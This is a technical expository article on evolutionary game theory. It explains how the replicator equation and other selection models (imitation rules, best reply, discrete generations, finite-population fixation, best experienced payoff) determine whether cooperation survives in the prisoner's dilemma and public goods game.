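# Replicator dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game: the standard results and how they depend on the selection model

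## How the replicator equation turns payoffs into changing shares of a population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which each individual follows a fixed way of behaving, called a strategy, and a strategy's success depends on what the rest of the population does. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, and economists and other social scientists later used it to describe people who learn and copy one another. Its main tool is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share of the population grows at a per-head rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) describes it as still the most widely used equation in the field, half a century after its introduction.

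In both the two-player prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which is played in larger groups, each individual earns more by withholding help, but everyone earns less when all withhold it than when all help. Theorists use the replicator equation to work out when helpers vanish from a population, when they coexist with those who do not help, and when the strategies rise and fall in cycles. The payoffs alone do not determine these results, because a population changes only through a process, such as breeding or imitation, that acts on those payoffs. The replicator equation is one of many models of that process.

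### The two games

The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

In either column the defector's payoff is higher by exactly c = 1. Defection therefore has strict dominance over cooperation: it earns more whatever the other player does. Two defectors nevertheless get 0 each where two cooperators would have got 2. (A prisoner's dilemma in the wider sense needs only this ranking of the four payoffs. The equal gap in both columns is peculiar to the donation game, and it makes the algebra unusually easy.)

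In the public goods game, N players each decide whether to put c into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r and all N members share it equally, contributors or not. Take N = 4, r = 2 and c = 1, so that every contribution returns 0.5 to each member, including the one who made it:

| Contributors among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
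| Withhold | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The gap is again constant, at c − rc/N = 0.5. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that one round in a group of N is equivalent to each member playing N − 1 pairwise games with the others, at least in a population without structure. In the example a contributor gives 0.5 to each of three others at a net cost of 0.5, which is the same as three donation games with b = 0.5 and c = 1/6. (If r is larger than N, a contributor gets back more than the contribution cost, and the dilemma is gone.)

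### From payoffs to growth rates

Suppose that a very large population plays the donation game and is well-mixed, meaning that every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Let x be the share of cooperators. Anyone's partner is a cooperator with probability x, so cooperators earn f = bx − c on average and defectors earn g = bx. At x = 0.6 these come to 0.8 and 1.8. The population average m weights the two by their shares: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.2. Cooperators fall 0.4 short of the average, and this shortfall is their per-head growth rate. Multiplying by their share gives the speed at which the share itself moves:

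dx/dt = x(f − m) = 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24

With more strategies the form stays the same. If strategy i has share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − m), where m is the sum of xⱼfⱼ over all strategies j.

In games with more than two players, the payoffs fᵢ are often nonlinear functions of the shares, because each payoff is an average over all the groups that could form at random. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) find in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, the standard survey, that many of the basic results extend to this case. Under the replicator equation, a share of zero stays at zero, so a strategy that has died out does not return.

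When there are only two strategies, f − m equals (1 − x)(f − g), and the equation shrinks to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g).

The direction of change depends only on the sign of the payoff gap. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff has no effect, and neither does adding a constant to a single column of the payoff table, because everyone who meets that kind of partner gets the extra. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number changes only the speed. In the donation game the gap is −c at every x, so the benefit b does not affect the dynamics, and cooperators decline from any mixed starting population.

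For a general game between strategies A and B, with x the share of A, two numbers settle the matter. Let u be how much more A earns than B against an A player, and v how much more A earns than B against a B player. The gap is then ux + v(1 − x), and it can vanish at an interior equilibrium, a rest point with both strategies present, at x* = v/(v − u). Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort the possibilities into four:

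| Signs | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u and v both negative (or both positive) | Dominance: B (or A) takes over from any mixed start | Donation game with A as cooperation: u = v = −1 |
| u negative, v positive | Coexistence: the population settles at x* | Snowdrift game: u = −0.5, v = 2, x* = 0.8 |
| u positive, v negative | Bistability: A takes over from above x*, B from below | Coordination game: u = 1, v = −2, x* = 2/3 |
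| u = v = 0 | Neutrality: every x is a rest point | Two names for the same behaviour |

In the snowdrift game, both players get b if at least one of them does the work, and they split the cost c if both do. The figures in the table again use b = 3 and c = 1. This small change from the donation game lets cooperators make up four fifths of the population in the long run, because a player does better by doing the work when the other won't. In the coordination game, two A players get 1 each, two B players get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. A takes over only if it starts with more than two thirds of the population. B takes over from a wider range of starting points, so it is called risk-dominant.

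Three strategies allow many more patterns of motion than two. Hofbauer and Sigmund count 33 generic ones, including the endless cycling of rock-scissors-paper. With four strategies, chaos appears in simulations.

### Two ways to derive the equation

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. They treated payoffs as contributions to reproductive success, simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies, and looked for a strategy that no rare mutant could beat once most of the population had adopted it. All-out aggression failed this test, but fighting by convention and hitting back when attacked passed. The test was static, so it identified populations that would resist a mutant but didn't show how the shares of strategies would change in any other population.

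Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation for how the shares of strategies in a population change over time. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983, after Richard Dawkins's word for anything that makes copies of itself. The same mathematics had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

Taylor and Jonker derived the replicator equation from a model of reproduction. Suppose that offspring inherit their parent's strategy and that the number of individuals using strategy i grows exponentially at rate rᵢ. The total population then grows at the average of these rates across all individuals. Strategy i's share is its number divided by the total, so by the quotient rule the share's relative growth rate is rᵢ minus the average. Replacing rᵢ with the payoff fᵢ gives the replicator equation.

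That last substitution assumes that the types grow at different rates only because of the game. Tarnita and Traulsen examine what happens without this assumption, in a model where crowding limits total numbers. In one of their examples, type 1 suffers an effect of −3 from its own kind and −5 from type 2, while type 2 gains 1 from type 1 and suffers −4 from its own kind. The ranking is that of a prisoner's dilemma with type 1 as the cooperators, and when both types have the same growth rate in isolation, type 1 dies out. If type 1's rate in isolation is instead 1.5 and type 2's is 1, the two coexist, with type 1 at about 18 percent of the population. When these rates differ, an equation in the shares alone can't describe how the shares change, because the change also depends on the total numbers. The assumption is easier to defend within one species, where the types differ only in a single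 behaviour, than between, say, two strains of microbe.

Copying also leads to the replicator equation. Suppose that individuals occasionally compare their payoff with that of a random other, and that if the other earns more, they switch to its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In the population with 60 percent cooperators, the chance that a comparison is made by a cooperator observing a defector is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The payoff gap is 1, and defectors never switch because they earn more, so the cooperators' share falls at a rate of 0.24 per unit of time, as before.

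In the general case, strategy i gains followers from each worse strategy j at rate xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) and loses them to each better one at rate xᵢxⱼ(fⱼ − fᵢ). Since a loss is a negative gain, the net gain from any strategy j is xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ), and summing over all j gives xᵢ(fᵢ − m). Sandholm (2018) shows in *Minicourse on Evolutionary Game Theory* that the result also holds when individuals compare their payoffs from one random encounter instead of their average payoffs.

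Copying produces the replicator equation here because switching is linear in payoffs. *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists two more copying rules that produce it. In one, the chance of copying another player rises linearly with that player's payoff, and in the other, it falls linearly with the copier's own payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that some models of reinforcement learning, in which a single player gradually repeats actions that have earned good payoffs, also follow the replicator equation or a closely related one on average.

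Both derivations treat shares as continuous quantities, which is exact only in an infinite population. A theorem by Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull, which Sandholm presents for populations that revise their strategies one individual at a time, justifies using the equation for finite populations. Over any fixed period, the probability that the population's random path stays within any chosen distance of the equation's solution approaches 1 as the population size Z grows. This result does not extend to unlimited time, because without mutation, a finite population whose members sometimes copy in either direction eventually ends up with one strategy, even where the equation predicts coexistence. Traulsen and Hauert add that the average wait in that case grows exponentially with Z.

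### What a selection model fixes

The fitness function, the update rule, mutation, noise, the population size and who meets whom together determine how payoffs change the shares of a population, and they make up the selection model. The replicator equation uses the simplest version of most of these, with no mutation, an infinite population and random meetings.

A fitness function converts payoffs, which can be negative, into a nonnegative measure of success at reproducing or attracting imitators. The usual choices for a payoff π are 1 − w + wπ, with w small enough to keep the result positive, and the exponential exp(wπ), where w is the strength of selection. Weak selection is the limit in which w approaches zero and the game only slightly affects who reproduces or attracts imitators. With the exponential form and payoffs of 0.8 for a cooperator and 1.8 for a defector, the defector is 2.7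 times as fit as the cooperator when w = 1 and 1 percent fitter when w = 0.01. Hauert and McAvoy defend the weak limit as realistic because success in life depends on many things besides one game, and they acknowledge that it also makes the mathematics tractable.

In the simplest form of mutation, an individual changes strategy at random with a small probability μ, regardless of payoffs. Noise covers mistakes in comparing payoffs or copying strategies and, in finite populations, chance differences in who reproduces.

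The update rule is the step in which one individual replaces another or changes strategy. Some rules model reproduction. With discrete generations, everyone reproduces at once, and the next share of strategy i is xᵢ(fᵢ + B)/(m + B), where B is a background payoff large enough to keep fᵢ + B positive for every strategy. With B = 10, the cooperators' share in the running example drops from 0.6 to about 0.579 in one generation. The Wright-Fisher process is the finite version, in which the Z members of each new generation are drawn at random from a large pool of offspring. In the Moran process, one individual at a time reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Theorists often summarise a finite process by its fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting with one or a few individuals takes over the population.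 This probability is 1/Z for a single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

Other rules describe copying. In Fermi imitation, an individual compares itself with a random other and switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wd)), where d is the other's payoff minus its own. It usually moves towards the higher payoff but sometimes makes a mistake. Under "imitate the better", it makes no such mistakes and switches whenever the other earns more, however small the difference. Best reply does not involve copying. Now and then an individual adopts whichever strategy earns most against the current population, even one that nobody is using, so lost strategies can come back. The logit rule is a noisy version of best reply, in which strategies that earn more are more likely to be chosen but every strategy has some chance.

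In a very large population each rule turns into a differential equation. For two strategies they look like this:

| Update rule | dx/dt |
|---|---|
| Copying with probability linear in the payoff gap | x(1 − x)(f − g), times a constant |
| Moran process | x(1 − x)(f − g)/(m + K), with K = (1 − w)/w |
| Fermi imitation | x(1 − x) tanh(w(f − g)/2) |
| Imitate the better | x(1 − x) if f > g, and −x(1 − x) if f < g |
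| Best reply | 1 − x if f > g, and −x if f < g |

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, worked out the first two rows. The Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation, the ordinary equation divided by a measure of average fitness. This division changes the speed but not the rest points. Fermi imitation gives a related nonlinear equation with similar properties, according to *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2010). In every row, dx/dt has the same sign as f − g when the population is mixed. So with two strategies in one large, well-mixed population without mutation, the choice among these five rules cannot change which end state the population reaches.

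The standard and adjusted replicator equations can produce different dynamics when two populations play against each other, because each population has its own average fitness and so its own speed. In a mating game between males and females that Traulsen and colleagues study, the standard equation produces closed cycles around the mixed equilibrium, while the adjusted one produces an inward spiral.

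### Stable states, Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable strategies

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy or mixture of strategies that is a best reply to itself, so against a population in that state, nobody could earn more by doing something else. It is strict if every alternative earns less. Hofbauer and Sigmund collect the links between Nash equilibria and the replicator equation in the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and every strict one is asymptotically stable, meaning that the population stays close to it and returns after a small disturbance. Conversely, a rest point is a Nash equilibrium if it is stable or if a population that starts with all strategies present converges to it.

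An unstable rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the donation game, a population of only cooperators is at rest because there is no other strategy to copy, but it is not at a Nash equilibrium, and any defectors who arrive will spread. The folk theorem also holds for smooth monotone imitation rules, under which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher per-head growth rates.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, has to meet a stricter standard. Maynard Smith and Price defined strategy I as an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either I earns more against I than J does, or the two tie and I earns more against J than J earns against itself. The second condition is needed because a mutant that does equally well against I can spread by chance until mutants begin to meet one another. Defection in the donation game meets the first condition, since a defector earns 0 against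 a defector and a cooperator earns −1. The snowdrift mixture of 80 percent cooperation has to meet the second, since every strategy earns the same against it. Against a mutant that always cooperates, for example, the mixture earns 2.6 and another such mutant earns 2.5.

Under the replicator equation, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is always asymptotically stable. With two strategies, the converse also holds, apart from degenerate cases, but with three, an asymptotically stable equilibrium need not be an ESS. Taylor and Jonker give an example whose equilibrium mixes the strategies in the ratio 15 : 11 : 9. It is not an ESS because a group of newcomers split 18 : 17 between the first two strategies earns more on average than the residents. But each strategy grows according to its own payoff, not the group's average. The second strategy therefore outgrows the first, which changes the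 population's mix, and the population spirals back to the equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker interpret an ESS as also resisting groups whose members could pool their gains.

The guarantee that an ESS is stable also holds only for the continuous equation. Taylor and Jonker describe another three-strategy game in which the even mixture is an ESS and the population spirals slowly into it under the continuous equation. With discrete generations, each step overshoots the curve a little, so the population moves outward instead.

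## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma: why cooperators disappear

In the donation game a defector earns c more than a cooperator, whatever the mix of the population. With that gap, the two-strategy replicator equation for the cooperators' share x becomes

dx/dt = −cx(1 − x).

The share of cooperators declines along a logistic curve. It falls slowly at first, when there are few defectors to reproduce or be imitated, fastest when the population is evenly split, and slowly again once few cooperators remain.

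### The exact solution

The equation is easiest to solve through the odds x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector. The odds grow at the cooperators' per-head rate minus the defectors' per-head rate. That difference is always −c, so the odds shrink exponentially. If the cooperators' share starts at x₀, then

x(t) = x₀e^(−ct) / (1 − x₀ + x₀e^(−ct)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and 90 percent cooperators at the start, the population develops like this:

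| Time | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.30 | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 31% | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 14% | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 6% | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

For cooperators to fall to 10 percent, their odds must drop from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, which takes ln 81, or about 4.4 time units. Over the same period, the average payoff, (b − c)x, drops from 1.8 to 0.2. Defectors then earn 0.3, less than the 1.7 that cooperators earned at the start. These falling payoffs don't slow the decline of cooperators, because a strategy's growth rate depends only on the difference between its payoff and the current average.

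The benefit b does not affect how fast cooperators decline, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive help. With b = 30, cooperators still take 4.4 time units to fall from 90 to 10 percent, although the average payoff now drops from 26.1 to 2.9. A larger b would favour cooperators only if they met one another more often than they would by chance.

The time unit depends on the strength of selection. If fitness is 1 − w + wπ, w multiplies the right-hand side of the equation, as *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* shows. At w = 0.01, the same fall takes about 440 time units.

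### Other payoffs

A general prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. They satisfy T > R > P > S, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)[(T − R)x + (P − S)(1 − x)].

The expression in square brackets is positive for every x, so there is no interior equilibrium and the population still ends up with only defectors. With R = 1 and P = 0, Hauert (2003) finds in *2×2 games* that every mixed population reaches this same end state for all T > 1 and S < 0.

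The speed of the decline now depends on the share of cooperators. King (2019), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, shows that a few defectors among cooperators multiply at rate T − R, while a few cooperators among defectors die out at rate P − S. In the donation game both rates equal c. In King's example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so the rates are 2 and 1, and cooperators fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in about 3.0 time units.

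The average payoff can rise before it falls. If T + S is larger than 2R, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators do, so the first defectors raise the average. With T = 7 and the other payoffs as before, the average rises from 3 to about 3.08 when a sixth of the population defects, then falls to 1 as the remaining cooperators disappear.

### Why monotone imitation always removes cooperation

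The replicator equation is one of many copying rules that end in defection. Mertikopoulos and Viossat define monotone imitation rules as those of the form dxᵢ/dt = xᵢgᵢ, where the growth rate gᵢ varies continuously with the state of the population and is lower than gⱼ exactly when strategy i earns less than strategy j.

If strategy j strictly dominates strategy i, then i dies out under every such rule, provided that both are present at the start. The proof follows the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ:

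1. The ratio grows at the per-head rate gᵢ − gⱼ. Strategy i earns less in every state of the population, so this rate is always negative.
2. The rate is continuous, and the set of possible states is closed and bounded, so the rate cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. It stays at or below −ε for some positive number ε.
3. The ratio therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt). Since xⱼ is never more than 1, xᵢ must go to zero.

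Under the replicator equation, ε equals c in the donation game and the bound is exact, so it gives the solution above. With general payoffs, ε is the smaller of T − R and P − S.

Viossat (2011) traces the history of the theorem in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*. Ethan Akin proved it for the replicator equation in 1980, and John Nachbar extended it to monotone rules in 1990. In 1992, Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed that strategies dominated by a mixture of other strategies also die out under a narrower class of rules close to the replicator equation.

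Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, showed that if a selection rule makes growth rates a function of payoffs, that function must be convex for the rule to remove every dominated pure strategy, including those dominated only by a mixture. Convexity means that an extra unit of payoff adds at least as much growth at high payoffs as at low ones.

An example adapted from Viossat shows that a strategy strictly dominated by a mixed strategy can take over under a monotone rule. Suppose that conditions alternate, so that strategy A earns 1 and 9 in turn, strategy B earns 9 and 1, and strategy M always earns 4.9. Tossing a coin between A and B earns 5 on average at every moment, so this mixture strictly dominates M. But if growth rates equal the square root of payoffs, A and B grow at an average rate of 2 and M grows at about 2.2, so M takes over.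 This cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because the dominating strategy, defection, is pure.

Monotonicity is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) describes a non-monotone copying rule that still removes every pure strategy dominated by another pure strategy. Other non-monotone rules, such as those biased towards copying rare or common behaviour, can allow cooperators to persist.

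### Rules that do not rely on copying

The theorem does not cover best reply or other rules that let individuals adopt a strategy nobody is using. Under the Smith rule, which comes from a model of how drivers choose routes, an individual picks a strategy at random from all those available and adopts it with a probability proportional to how much the switch would raise the individual's payoff. The Brown-von Neumann-Nash rule is similar, but the probability depends on how far the new strategy's payoff exceeds the population average.

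With only two strategies, all of these rules also lead to defection. Only switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff, so cooperators become defectors and none switch back. The table shows how long each rule takes in the donation game with c = 1, starting from 90 percent cooperators.

| Rule | dx/dt | Time to 10% | Time to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | −cx(1 − x) | 4.4 | 6.8 |
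| Fermi imitation, w = 1 | −x(1 − x) tanh(c/2) | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Imitate the better | −x(1 − x) | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Best reply | −x | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Smith | −cx | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | −cx² | 8.9 | 98.9 |

The time units depend on how often individuals reconsider their strategies, so the shape of each decline is more informative than the numbers in a single column. Under the first five rules, the cooperators' share eventually falls exponentially. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash rule, the incentive to switch fades as the average payoff approaches the defectors' payoff, and the cooperators' share eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t.

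A population of cooperators alone, which stays at rest under the three copying rules, starts to decline at once under the other three.

The rules agree here because the game has only two strategies. Viossat notes that the best-reply rule also eliminates strictly dominated pure strategies in larger games, since every strategy that is not a best reply declines exponentially. Under the Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash rules, such dominated strategies may survive in larger games.

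### Discrete generations

Each strategy's share of the population changes in jumps when a species breeds once a season, or when people all revise their behaviour at the same time. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three models of such jumps. All three approach the replicator equation as the time step δ shrinks.

The first is biological reproduction. With a background payoff B, each generation multiplies the odds of cooperation by (bx − c + B)/(bx + B). This factor is below 1, so cooperators still vanish, but the speed now depends on b. A larger b slows the decline because it makes c a smaller share of the total payoff. With c = 1 and B = 10, cooperators fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in about 48 generations if b = 3 and about 108 if b = 30. The elimination theorem also holds in this model when the dominating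 strategy is pure, but it can fail when only a mixed strategy dominates, as Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1992.

In the second model, exponential weights, each step multiplies a strategy's share by e^(δ × payoff), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Computer scientists use this rule as a learning algorithm. In the donation game, it multiplies the odds by e^(−δc) at every step, so the population stays exactly on the continuous curve for any step size.

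The third model is imitation with an additive step:

new x = x − δcx(1 − x)

The step size matters here because shares stay between 0 and 1 from every starting point only if δc ≤ 1. With δc = 1, the new share is x², and cooperators go from 90 percent to 81, 66, 43, 19 and 3 percent over five steps. With δc = 2, a population with 40 percent cooperators would move to minus 8 percent, because each cooperator's probability of switching, δc(1 − x), would be 1.2.

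Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2017), in *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics*, find the corresponding limit for general payoffs. With R = 1, P = 0 and a step of 1, some shares turn negative whenever S is below −1. The ratio form without a background payoff also has problems with negative payoffs, and they argue that neither form is generally the better model. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, report that for T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, the additive map settles at the same points as the continuous equation. Most studies of two-strategy dilemmas use payoffs in this range.

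As long as the shares stay between 0 and 1, large steps cannot produce cycles or chaos in the prisoner's dilemma. Every step lowers x, so x must converge, and its only possible limit is zero. In games like snowdrift, however, large steps can carry the population back and forth across the interior equilibrium. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that both the additive and the exponential model can become chaotic in these games, while the biological model always converges.

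### Finite populations

In a population of Z individuals, chance can carry even a disadvantageous strategy to fixation. To find the probability, suppose that the number of cooperators, i, changes by at most one at a time. Let φᵢ be the probability that cooperators eventually take over from i. It must equal the average of the probabilities after the next step, so

(chance of a rise) × (φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ) = (chance of a fall) × (φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

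Each increment in φ is therefore γᵢ times the one before, where γᵢ is the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise. The first increment is φ₁ itself, because φ₀ = 0. All Z increments add up to 1, because cooperators have already won when i = Z. This gives the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive for a single newcomer:

φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(Z−1))

If payoffs have no influence, every γ is 1 and the formula gives the neutral value 1/Z. In a prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs, defectors earn more at every i, so the number of cooperators is always more likely to fall than to rise under both the Moran process and Fermi imitation. Every γ therefore exceeds 1, which puts φ₁ below 1/Z at any strength of selection.

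The exact value requires the payoff gap in a finite population, where nobody plays against itself. A cooperator has i − 1 cooperators among its Z − 1 possible partners and a defector has i, so the gap is

G = c + b/(Z − 1).

In a finite population, the benefit b widens the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators, because a cooperator can help every member of the population except itself. With b = 3 and c = 1, this doubles the gap from 1 to 2 in a population of four, but adds only 3 percent in a population of Z = 100.

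Under Fermi imitation γ is e^(wG) at every i, and the sum is a geometric series:

φ₁ = (e^(wG) − 1) / (e^(wGZ) − 1)

As Traulsen and Hauert point out, a strategy with a constant payoff gap has the same chance of fixation as a mutant with a fixed relative fitness, here e^(−wG). For weak selection the formula reduces to

φ₁ ≈ 1/Z − w[c(Z − 1) + b]/(2Z),

and the Moran process gives the same approximation. With Z = 100, b = 3 and c = 1 this is 0.01 − 0.51w:

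| Strength of selection w | Exact φ₁ (Fermi) | Weak-selection formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.01 | 0.0057 | 0.0049 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000036 | −0.041 |

The approximation is accurate only when wZ is small. At w = 0.1, which might look like weak selection, it gives a negative probability.

The standard test of whether selection favours a strategy in a finite population is to compare φ₁ with 1/Z. *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* (2020) credits this test to several groups, including Martin Nowak and colleagues. In games with two stable end states, it leads to the one-third law. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* counts selection as favouring defection only if the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators is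 also greater than 1/Z. In the example with w = 0.01, that probability is 0.016, which meets this condition.

Cooperators are much more likely to take over when they start as a large group than as a single individual. Under the replicator equation, they are certain to go extinct even from a start of 90 percent. Under Fermi imitation, however, 90 cooperators facing 10 defectors take over with probability 0.85 at w = 0.01 and 0.36 at w = 0.1. At w = 1, the probability falls to about 3 in 100,000. Increasing the population size lowers the probability, as stronger selection does. With 9,000 cooperators among 10,000 and w = 0.1, it is below 10⁻⁴³.

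## The one-shot dilemma under other learning rules and under noise

In a large population playing the one-shot dilemma, defectors outcompete cooperators because their higher average payoff gives them a higher per-capita growth rate. Several selection models keep the same payoffs, but in them a higher average payoff no longer guarantees faster growth. In some, people judge an action by a few trials, or notice some strategies more often than their share of the population warrants. In others, random shocks hit the population, or a different formula converts payoffs into growth.

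### Trying each action and keeping the better

Under a rule that economists now call best experienced payoff, a person occasionally revises by trying every action k times, each time against a new random opponent, and then adopts the action with the highest average payoff. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the rule in 1998 with the example of someone new in town who drives each route to work a few times and then settles on the one that was fastest on average. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) studies how a population that follows this rule behaves in the prisoner's dilemma.

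In the donation game, suppose that a reviser meets j cooperators while trying out cooperation and j′ cooperators while trying out defection. The two totals are jb − kc and j′b, so cooperation comes out ahead if

(j − j′)b > kc.

Defection has the higher payoff against any given opponent, but here a reviser tries the two actions against different opponents. A reviser who happens to meet more cooperators while cooperating can wrongly conclude that cooperation has the higher payoff.

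With k = 1, cooperation wins only if the opponent cooperated in the cooperative trial and defected in the other, which happens with probability x(1 − x). People revise equally often whatever they are doing, so cooperators leave their strategy at rate x, and

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − x = −x².

Rajiv Sethi showed in 2000 that cooperators vanish from every starting point. But they vanish as slowly as under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash rule, which gives the same equation when c = 1.

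A second trial changes the outcome. With k = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, a reviser faces these possibilities for each action:

| Cooperators met in two trials | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | (1 − x)² | 2x(1 − x) | x² |
| Total from cooperating | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total from defecting | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Cooperation wins with 1 against 0, with 4 against 0 and with 4 against 3. In each case the reviser met more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. Adding up the probabilities gives

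dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)³ + x²(1 − x²) − x = x(1 − 5x + 6x² − 3x³).

The expression in the last brackets is positive for small x and reaches zero at x ≈ 0.282. The population settles at about 28 percent cooperators from any mixed start. A few cooperators can spread among defectors because two trials are twice as likely as one to include a meeting with a cooperator. New cooperators appear at a rate of about 2x, while existing ones drop out at a rate of only x.

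The same argument works for any larger k as long as the benefit from one extra cooperator outweighs the cost of cooperating k times, which in the donation game means b > kc.

| Trials of each action | Cooperators in the long run | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | b > c |
| 2 | 28.2% | b > 2c |
| 3 | 33.2% | b > 3c |
| 10 | 41.0% | b > 10c |
| 100 | 47.2% | b > 100c |

The share of cooperators never reaches one half, because the two sets of trials are equally likely to contain more cooperators, and defection earns more when they contain the same number. With fixed payoffs, more trials eventually restore defection, because the average payoffs in large samples are close to the true averages, and defection's true average is higher by c. At b = 3 and c = 1, a reviser who tries each action three times can meet one cooperator while cooperating and none while defecting. The two actions then earn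 exactly the same, so the way people break ties matters. With four trials of each action, cooperation earns more only if its trials include at least two more cooperators than defection's. This almost never happens when cooperators are rare, so they die out.

For a general prisoner's dilemma, Arigapudi and colleagues require both T − R and P − S to be smaller than (R − P)/(k − 1). Whether rare cooperators can spread depends only on the limit on P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. With two or three trials and P − S below its limit, the population settles at 24 to 33 percent cooperators, however large the temptation T is.

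Under the best experienced payoff rule, growth rates don't follow average payoffs, because a win by 1 has the same effect as a win by 6. Small samples alone don't cause this. If people compare payoffs from single encounters and switch with a probability proportional to the difference, the population still follows the replicator equation, because the sampled differences average out to the difference in average payoffs.

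As evidence, Arigapudi and colleagues point to Friederike Mengel's 2018 survey of 29 laboratory sessions in which strangers played a one-shot dilemma. On average, 37 percent cooperated. Cooperation was lower where P − S was larger, and T − R made no difference, which is roughly the pattern that two or three trials would produce. A rival model, in which people make more mistakes when payoffs are close, predicts that both differences matter. The trial-based model fits the level of cooperation less well. In the median session P − S equaled R − P, which is the limit for two trials and twice the limit for three, so the model predicts no cooperation in about half of the sessions and at most 33 percent in the rest. Arigapudi and colleagues expect that it may fit better when people see only their own payoffs and do not know the game.

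### Copying that favours rare or common strategies

Monotone imitation assumes that a reviser considers each strategy in proportion to the number of people using it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat argue that this assumption is left over from the replicator equation's origin in biology. People may well look around before choosing whom to copy, and many natural ways of doing so favour either rare strategies or common ones.

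Suppose, for instance, that revisers are curious about behaviour other than their own. A reviser who first meets someone with the same strategy tries once more to find someone with the other one. The reviser then copies that person with a probability proportional to the person's payoff plus a background payoff B. A cooperator finds a defector with probability (1 − x) + x(1 − x), or (1 − x)(1 + x), and a defector finds a cooperator with probability x(2 − x). Apart from a constant that sets the speed, the cooperators' share changes at the rate

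dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(2 − x)(B + bx − c) − (1 + x)(B + bx)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and B = 10, the expression in square brackets is 8 − 16x − 6x², which is positive when x is below 0.43 and negative when x is above it. Cooperators settle at 43 percent of the population, and they always earn 1 less than defectors.

Cooperators persist because they get extra attention when they are rare. A defector usually meets another defector first and looks again, which nearly doubles the chance of finding a cooperator. A cooperator usually meets a defector first, so it doesn't look again. The extra attention to cooperators makes up for their lower payoff.

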